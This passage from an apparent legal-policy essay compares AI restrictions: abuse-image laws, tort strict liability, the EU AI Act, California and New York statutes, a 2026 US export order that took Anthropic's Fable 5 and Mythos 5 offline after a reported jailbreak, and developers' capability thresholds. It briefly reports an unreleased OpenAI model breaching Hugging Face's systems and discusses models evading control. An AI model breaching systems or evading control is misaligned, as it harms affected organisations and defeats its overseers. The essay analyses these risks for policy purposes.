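Neither image company is likely to be guilty of the UK offence in section 72, because neither made its model for creating abuse images. The section does not mention missing safeguards. A prosecutor might argue that an unfiltered model "facilitates" the creation of such images, but the model would still have to be made or adapted for that use. Once someone fine-tunes the model to produce them, it is illegal, even if it still makes lawful images well. Unlike the Budapest Convention's rule on hacking tools, the UK offence doesn't require abuse to be the tool's primary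 purpose.

An amendment moved in the House of Lords would have covered general models. According to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), it would have required providers of online services, including generative AI, to assess how likely people were to use the service to create abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom or the National Crime Agency. Section 72 as enacted does not include these duties.

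The EU ban covers careless companies that the UK offence would not. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who adapts a model at home for their own use is mainly a matter for criminal law. In June 2026 the EU's governments and lawmakers agreed on tougher criminal rules under which designers of AI systems that create child abuse images could go to prison, according to AFP's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026).

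### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Laws elsewhere also tend to restrict what people do with AI. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including the UK, Brazil, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. They chose places that host no developer of the most advanced models, which excluded the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI or its particular risks. Their final set contained 101 documents, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

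Of the 127 prohibitions the researchers found, 90 targeted a use (a specific application or setting, regardless of capability), 24 targeted a capability (what a system can do, regardless of use), and 13 targeted an outcome (a harmful result, regardless of design or intent). About half of the use prohibitions were in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, or roughly five. The capability prohibitions came mostly from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India. Only one of the 127 prohibitions dealt with help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none dealt with offensive cyber capability.

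These counts are rough. The researchers normally recorded one provision per section, so a ban split into three sections counts three times. They included non-binding guidance and bills that had not passed, and left out defence and national security, where some of the strictest rules may be. Some of the capability prohibitions may also really be about propensity, meaning what a system does unasked. For example, Emirati ethics documents rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. These limitations seem unlikely to reverse the overall balance, which is almost four prohibitions on use for every one on capability.

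Schwab and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that authorities can test a capability before release but can enforce a rule about uses or outcomes only after misconduct or harm. Article 5 is a partial exception, since much of it bans placing a system on the market. A regulator could stop sales of the unfiltered image model after the regulator's own tests produced illegal pictures, before any customer had made one.

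None of the Article 5 prohibitions described above is a capability ban by the study's definition. The rules on manipulation and vulnerability depend on a system's objective or effect, and the rule on social scoring depends on its consequences. The rules on crime prediction and face scraping depend on the method used, and the rule on emotion recognition depends on the setting. The British offence depends on the purpose for which somebody made or adapted the tool. The EU's image rule is the closest to a capability ban because it can prohibit a general model that nobody meant for abuse, but adequate safeguards make the same model lawful.

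A true capability ban would also have to set a threshold for how much ability is allowed. Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition that sets such a threshold in any of the twenty jurisdictions.

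## Laws that weigh a system's risk: liability, frontier-model statutes and export control

A law can judge an AI system by the harm it is likely to do, regardless of anyone's intent. American tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for an injury, has treated some dangerous activities this way since the nineteenth century. Newer statutes in the EU, California and New York use measures of risk to decide which AI developers have extra duties. In June 2026 the US government used export control, the law on sending sensitive technology abroad, to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

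### Abnormally dangerous activities

Most people who sue over an accident must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they only have to prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm. Courts apply it to a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of someone hit by rubble from a dynamite blast, who can expect compensation even if the blaster took reasonable precautions.

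Judges often take their test from the Restatement of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of American case law. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, quotes section 520 of the second edition, which lists six factors:

- a high risk of some harm to other people or their property;
- the likelihood that the harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
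- how uncommon the activity is;
- whether the activity is inappropriate for the place;
- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

Suppose a construction firm uses dynamite to clear rock beside a row of houses. The explosion could easily crack a wall and might kill someone. The firm can measure its charges and cover the rock with heavy mats, but no amount of care guarantees that every fragment stays on the site. Few people blast rock, and a residential street is a bad place to do it. The last factor might favour the firm if it is building a much-needed tunnel, but the other five would probably make it liable.

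Courts do not simply count the factors. Many treat the reasonable-care factor as decisive, according to a legal handbook's *Section 16.35 Reasonable Care Would Have Removed the Danger* (2016). Pearson's concurring opinion in *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co* rejects strict liability based only on a high risk and the likelihood of great harm.

The case that Sykes analyses shows why that factor matters. In 1979 a railway tank car near Chicago leaked 4,000 gallons of a toxic chemical, and the clean-up cost almost a million dollars. The trial judge held the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it through a residential area. Judge Richard Posner reversed the decision on appeal. He reasoned that a carefully maintained tank car was very unlikely to leak, so negligence law could deal with the problem. He contrasted the leak with an old case about a balloonist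 who crashed into a vegetable garden in New York City. Balloonists of the time could not prevent such accidents by being careful, but strict liability gave them a reason to fly somewhere emptier, less often or not at all.

The third edition of the Restatement reduces the test to two conditions, and *Strict Liability*, a set of teaching notes from Lewis & Clark Law School, reproduces them. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when all actors take reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The notes describe a farmer who burns straw on his fields. He takes every sensible precaution, but such fires still escape about one time in ten. Despite this large residual risk, the farmer would not be strictly liable if most of his neighbours cleared their fields the same way.

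### Would running a frontier model qualify?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The argument for treating its developer like a blasting firm starts from the limits of safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* points out that developers describe their models as improving rapidly at cyberattacks and their guardrails as bound to be imperfect. Anthropic has written that it suspects no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). If so, reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

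The common-usage factor depends on how one describes the activity. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, but only a few companies train them. The trial judge in the tank car case counted how many people take part in an activity, not how often it happens. Since the developer is the defendant, the activity should be training and offering the model, which is uncommon. The location factor is harder to apply because people can reach a model on the internet from almost anywhere. Limiting access to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is probably the closest equivalent to moving a blast to a remote quarry.

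Opponents can reply that frontier models are extremely valuable and that experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. They can also argue, like Posner, that negligence law is adequate. Lawfare notes that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that for frontier models the accepted standard already includes documented testing and a plan to halt development and deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. If a developer had no such plan, a victim could therefore sue it for negligence and would not need strict liability. Sykes observes that modern American courts resist extending strict liability to new activities.

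The third Restatement creates another difficulty because its test concerns the risk that remains when *all* actors take reasonable care. A criminal who uses a model to attack a water company is not taking reasonable care. If a court disregards the risk created by his wrongdoing, it leaves out much of the danger of misuse. Blasting, by contrast, can throw rock at a passer-by even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The rule therefore fits AI systems that cause unintended damage better than those that help criminals. It also covers only physical harm, so it would not help customers whose bank accounts a hacker had emptied.

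Current law therefore gives victims of misuse a weak claim to strict liability. Victims of a system that escaped its developer's control would have a better claim, but they would still have to show that the risk was foreseeable and highly significant.

### A price on risk

The policy argument for strict liability is better than the argument from existing law. Sykes describes an influential test of reasonable care that compares the cost of a precaution with the size of the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. In an invented example, a developer could buy extra monitoring for $30 million a year. Without it, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that does $2 billion of damage, so the expected annual harm is $20 million. The monitoring costs more than the expected harm it would prevent, so negligence law doesn't require it, and if the attack happens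 the victims bear the loss.

Under strict liability the developer still wouldn't buy the monitoring, but it would have to pay for the damage caused by the attack. Offering the model would remain worthwhile if it made a profit of 100 million dollars a year, but if the profit were only 15 million, the developer would do better to withdraw it. Strict liability can therefore remove a dangerous product from the market without any official having to judge it too dangerous.

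This works only if profit is a fair measure of benefit and the developer can pay. A model that earns 15 million dollars but saves hospitals 50 million would also disappear. A company with assets of 100 million might ignore most of a 2-billion-dollar claim, because it could never pay that much. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes to solve both problems by copying the liability rules for nuclear power. The developer alone would be strictly liable for defined catastrophes, up to a cap that keeps the risk insurable and the premiums affordable.

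Scholars disagree about how much AI policy should rely on tort law. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung want it mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives it the main role. Weil's view is attractive for harms a company can afford to compensate, but much less so for mass killing.

Strict liability does not prohibit an activity. The court in *Arlington Forest Associates v. Exxon Corp* (1991), quoting an earlier judgment, said that the law tolerates an abnormally dangerous activity, but the company "must pay its way". *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would go further for AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous. It proposes strict liability by default, exemptions for developers who can show that their systems are safe, and legislation specifying when courts could order a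 developer to stop.

### "High-impact capabilities" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose models in addition to the prohibitions in Article 5. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission can also decide to classify a model this way after considering factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

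Capability is difficult to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Training compute is imperfect evidence of capability, much as quantity is imperfect evidence of purpose in the chemical treaty. A small model built only to design toxins could be more dangerous than a large one that mostly drafts letters.

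The definition also compares a model with its strongest rivals instead of setting a fixed level of danger, so the best model in the world would qualify even if it were harmless. This makes sense for monitoring the models whose abilities people understand least, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

The Act imposes duties on developers of models in this class, regardless of their intentions, but does not ban the models. A developer must test its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

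Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. It may first hold a structured dialogue in which the developer offers commitments. The EU can therefore remove a model from its market, but only through a separate decision about that model, not solely because the model crossed the compute threshold.

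### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's use, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

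The last of these applies only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it doesn't seem to cover an attack in which a criminal closely directs a model while breaking into a power company. The definition doesn't depend on the developer's intent, and it also excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form without a model.

SB 53 requires developers to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, but it does not prohibit releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish, and follow, a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain threshold and then releases one, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 therefore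 bans a release only when the company's own framework rules it out, and the company may later change that framework if it publishes its reasons.

New York came closer to a real prohibition. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage, from certain causes such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely. It drops the prohibition but requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

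In 2024, California's legislature had also passed SB 1047, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two state legislatures have thus approved risk-based prohibitions on frontier models, and neither became lasting law. One reasonable objection to both was that nobody could say in advance how much risk was unreasonable, so a developer would have learned the answer in court after a disaster. But negligence law has the same weakness, and courts have long used it.

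### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US federal government had no comparable statute in June 2026. A presidential order earlier that month set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release and deliberately avoided a licensing system, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military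 intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also stressed that the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models worried him.

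On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Business Standard's description of a copy, the letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before making either model available in any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

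The restriction covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Americans could legally keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. that day it had shut down both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note, called the restriction the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

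### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation summarised by HEAL Security, lets the department require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a foreign military-intelligence user. Officials can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, without public notice.

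The regulation therefore contains a kind of risk test, but the risk depends on who will get the technology and what they will do with it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation is also narrower than the order, because it concerns users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order applied to all foreign nationals. A Canadian asking Fable 5 about her holiday plans needed a licence, as did a Russian intelligence officer. The letter also didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

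Chatting with a model probably doesn't count as an export. The "deemed export" rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it to their home country. This clearly covers a foreign engineer who handles a model's weights. An ordinary user sends questions to Anthropic's computers and receives answers, but never sees the weights or the source code. The Harvard article notes that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has held that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on many of the answers. But foreigners can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from its compiled code, which the deemed-export rule exempts.

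Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible, though he wrote before the letter became public. He distinguished between controlling a model's weights, controlling its dangerous outputs and controlling all access to it. The regulations give some support for controlling outputs, because an answer that helps someone build a controlled cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. But that would justify blocking all access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

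Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He also thought it might conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so the order is weak authority for using export law against another model.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

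Officials gave several explanations, mostly through the press. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the model. An official told Axios that the safeguard failure had alarmed the administration and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

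David Sacks, a presidential adviser, accused Amodei of refusing to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

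The government also had an older suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). According to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved 111 organisations for access, after which Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

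Anthropic's first objection was that the bypass was narrow. The company had seen it reveal only a few simple, already known flaws, and no tester had found a method that unlocked the model's cyber capabilities in general. Its second objection was that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new frontier model releases.

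Later tests, which Anthropic ran itself, mostly support its position on these points. Several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had demonstrated an exploit, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small, inexpensive Haiku 4.5. Johnson, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, agrees that "by all accounts" the abilities Amazon reported were not cutting-edge. Fox Business had reported that Amazon and five other companies unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, but no public evidence seems to support this.

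The government's better argument is that more serious jailbreaks might have followed. Johnson writes that Amazon's report convinced officials that such jailbreaks were close. If the model behind the safeguards is as dangerous as Anthropic had claimed, a small flaw in them is a reason to worry about a larger one. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts nevertheless signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The same worry would also justify shutting down any powerful model with imperfect safeguards, but Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models.

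Anthropic's third objection was to the procedure. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei had called for a power to block frontier models that third-party assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also supports a blocking power but told MeriTalk that this decision did not follow a clear, rules-based process.

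This objection is the most convincing of the three. Even if the officials were right about the risk, Anthropic couldn't tell from the letter what level of safety would satisfy them. A 90-minute deadline might be defensible during an attack, but no one reported an attack.

### How the models came back

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) counts 18 days offline for both models, although the approved organisations got Mythos 5 back earlier.

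Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company accepted that the classifier would also block harmless programming requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both "extraordinarily strong".

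In a letter of 30 June, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick said Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to DW, Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

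In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic said it would give government testers early access to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It would also quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a way to score jailbreaks. The draft scores jailbreaks on how far they take someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work is needed to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. Based on the facts Anthropic reported, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion.

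### Capability, safeguards or conduct

The economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on an Anthropic advisory board, wrote in The Free Press that the government had "finally declared an AI model too dangerous for unrestricted use". He treats the order as a judgement of capability, and some of the evidence supports that reading. The order also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's finding concerned only Fable 5. The official who wanted the model locked down until the government was better prepared was worried about what it could do, and would have been worried whoever had developed it. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the administration had approved.

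But a change in capability cannot explain why the government changed its mind. Anthropic described new safeguards and commitments, but no reduction in what the underlying model could do. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, because only selected organisations could use it. The government was willing to let people it trusted use the full capability, the same position Anthropic had taken with Mythos Preview.

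The crisis began when a safeguard failed and ended partly because of a better one. An explanation based on safeguards fits Fable 5 well and resembles the EU's rule on image models, which makes a dangerous product lawful if it has adequate safeguards. It doesn't explain the order against Mythos 5, which was never meant to have the same safeguards. The improvement was also small. If the government's own testers thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, blocking one more technique that revealed nothing new can hardly have made an unacceptable model acceptable.

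Anthropic's conduct explains more of the difference. Officials complained that the company had brushed them off, and the promises in Lutnick's second letter all concern how it will behave. Conduct would also explain why rivals received no such order, even though their models could do what Amazon had reported. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may have made officials less patient, though nobody has shown that it caused the decision.

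A company's conduct can be a legitimate consideration, because a developer that hides problems or refuses to fix them makes any powerful model riskier. Regulators of aircraft and medicines take a company's record into account. But neither of Lutnick's legal provisions makes cooperation a criterion, and the two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to do anything. Most likely, the model's capability led officials to watch it closely, the bypass gave them a reason to act, and their distrust of Anthropic led them to choose a shutdown rather than request repairs.

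## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The June order gave Anthropic no standard to meet. AI developers' safety frameworks should avoid that problem, because a company decides in advance which abilities it considers dangerous, tests its models for them and promises to respond if it finds them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers agreed to publish thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025.

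Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but the frameworks now have some legal force. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must supply one. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a companion document explaining how its practices align with both sets of rules, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

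### What the companies measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it is measurable and OpenAI can describe how it would lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be impossible to cause without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

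OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold for each kind of ability. A model at High makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a model at Critical could open an unprecedented one. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering itself with laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, High includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical includes finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working exploits for them, all without human help.

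Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert backing, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

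*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares the wording of three companies' frameworks and finds that Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a cyberattack category but left its threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. So no threshold required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, which it did because of the model's cyber skills.

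Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In its September 2025 framework, a model reaches the cyber level if its help with major attacks would add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The biological level concerns similar help to attackers with low to medium resources. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, so a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching DeepMind's level, as Anterola and colleagues point out. In its February 2025 framework, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, described scenarios that could cause them, and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" any of those scenarios.

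The thresholds for automated AI research are easier to compare. Anthropic's threshold involves a doubling of the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings two years' worth. One of OpenAI's Critical criteria is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anterola and colleagues show that the two thresholds involve the same gain if "several" means three. Three months at five times the normal rate bring 15 months of progress, and a year at double the rate brings 24, so in both cases the developer ends up 12 months ahead of the trend.

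### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

At the High capability threshold, OpenAI requires strong security while it is developing the model. For biology and cyber, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. If a model has High cyber capability, OpenAI further requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale internally. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

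A rule about development is useful because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. For example, a thief could steal the weights. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI's halt was not a complete prohibition, because the company could end it by writing the missing standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, objected that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, and that the framework contained too little detail about the level of assurance to be much of a commitment.

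Crossing the CB-1 threshold does not stop Anthropic from releasing a model. As a precaution, the company has treated the threshold as crossed since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and it has released several models after that one. Under version 3.2 of its policy, a developer should make "a compelling argument" that individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The policy does not specify which test results would show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic makes that judgment in the system card, the report it publishes with each model.

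Toh and Jain (2026) report in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that Google DeepMind's thresholds trigger stronger security and deployment controls. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. Meta would also hold back a model that gave significant help towards one. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which eight of twelve published policies had conditions for halting development and nine had conditions for halting deployment.

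### Thresholds and the three legal tests

None of these thresholds requires that a capability have no lawful use, since a security firm could lawfully use even a model at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. The frameworks are closest to risk-benefit tests, as the table shows.

| Threshold | No-lawful-use test | Purpose test | Risk-benefit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | No match | Applies when OpenAI gives vetted users more access | Closest match: release depends on the risk left after safeguards |
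| OpenAI's Critical | Similar effect during a halt, because a good purpose is no excuse | Applies once OpenAI admits vetted users | Closest match after OpenAI sets a standard |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | No match | The definitions assume users who want weapons | Closest match: depends on whether catastrophe becomes more likely |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | No match | The definitions assume attackers | Closest match: depends on added expected harm |
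| Meta's "uniquely enable" | Similar effect if development stops | The misuse scenarios assume attackers | Closest match: depends on what attackers could do without the model |

Even the closest match is only half of a risk-benefit test, because the thresholds measure risk but not benefit. Medicines regulators accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill. By contrast, OpenAI's rule for High capability requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Read literally, the rule treats a model that speeds up cancer research the same as one that writes advertisements if the remaining risk is equal. In practice, a model's benefits probably influence what a company's leaders consider sufficient.

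The developer's good intentions don't exempt a model from any of these thresholds, but other people's intentions do matter. One place they matter is the threat model, the company's account of who might do what with the ability. OpenAI's biological threshold for High concerns novices, and the associated risk is terrorism by non-state groups. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns teams with expert backing. If nobody wanted to make a plague, a model's ability to explain how to make one would hardly be a severe misuse risk. The thresholds therefore rest on an estimate of how many people have such aims and how skilled they are.

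Intent also matters when a company chooses its customers. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws, and rated it Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, only a small group of vetted customers got it at first, through an access tier for authorised work such as testing a client's defences. If the vetting worked, it would exclude a criminal who wanted the model for the same kind of task. OpenAI is in effect screening customers by purpose, although this screening was necessary because the model had reached a capability threshold.

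Toh and Jain propose sorting AI systems into three tiers, with stricter conditions of access for more capable systems. A declared purpose could never lower the tier that a system's capability requires, so a company could not avoid identity checks and usage records by calling a model like GPT-6 Cyber a teaching aid. Schools could still use weaker models freely.

### Marginal risk

In June, Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, which was an argument about marginal risk. The same idea appears in OpenAI's framework, which requires a tracked harm to be "net new", and in Meta's, which uses the phrase "uniquely enable".

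The idea is reasonable in simple cases. A model that repeats the contents of a school chemistry textbook might help a poisoner, but so might the textbook, and withholding the model would protect nobody. The difficulty arises when the existing tools include other companies' models. If company A holds back a model because it would help novices make a dangerous virus, and company B then releases an equally capable one, A's model adds little to what novices can already do. By this standard, A may then release its model, even though the model itself has not changed. The word "uniquely", read literally, has the same effect, because neither of two equally helpful models uniquely enables the attack.

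Small increases in risk can also add up. In a hypothetical example, the chance of a certain attack is 10 in 10,000 each year, and every company may release a model that raises it by up to 1 in 10,000 above the current level. Ten releases can then double the chance without any company breaking the rule. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

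Developer A could reply that withholding its model now deprives honest users of the benefits and barely inconveniences criminals. That reply is strongest if developer B has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall them. If B offers its model only as an online service, B can still improve the safeguards, or a government can order the model offline, as happened to Fable 5. Releasing A's model would then give attackers another chance.

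OpenAI partly avoids the problem by using a fixed baseline. Its "net new" criterion compares a harm with what people could do without frontier AI, such as with the tools available in 2021, so B's release would not change whether A's model counts as dangerous. But the framework also has a section on marginal risk, which Anterola and colleagues interpret as making OpenAI's risk assessment depend on what other developers do. A fixed baseline seems right for deciding whether a capability is dangerous. Rivals' behaviour is relevant to the separate question of whether one company's restraint will do any good.

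### The release of GPT-6 Astra

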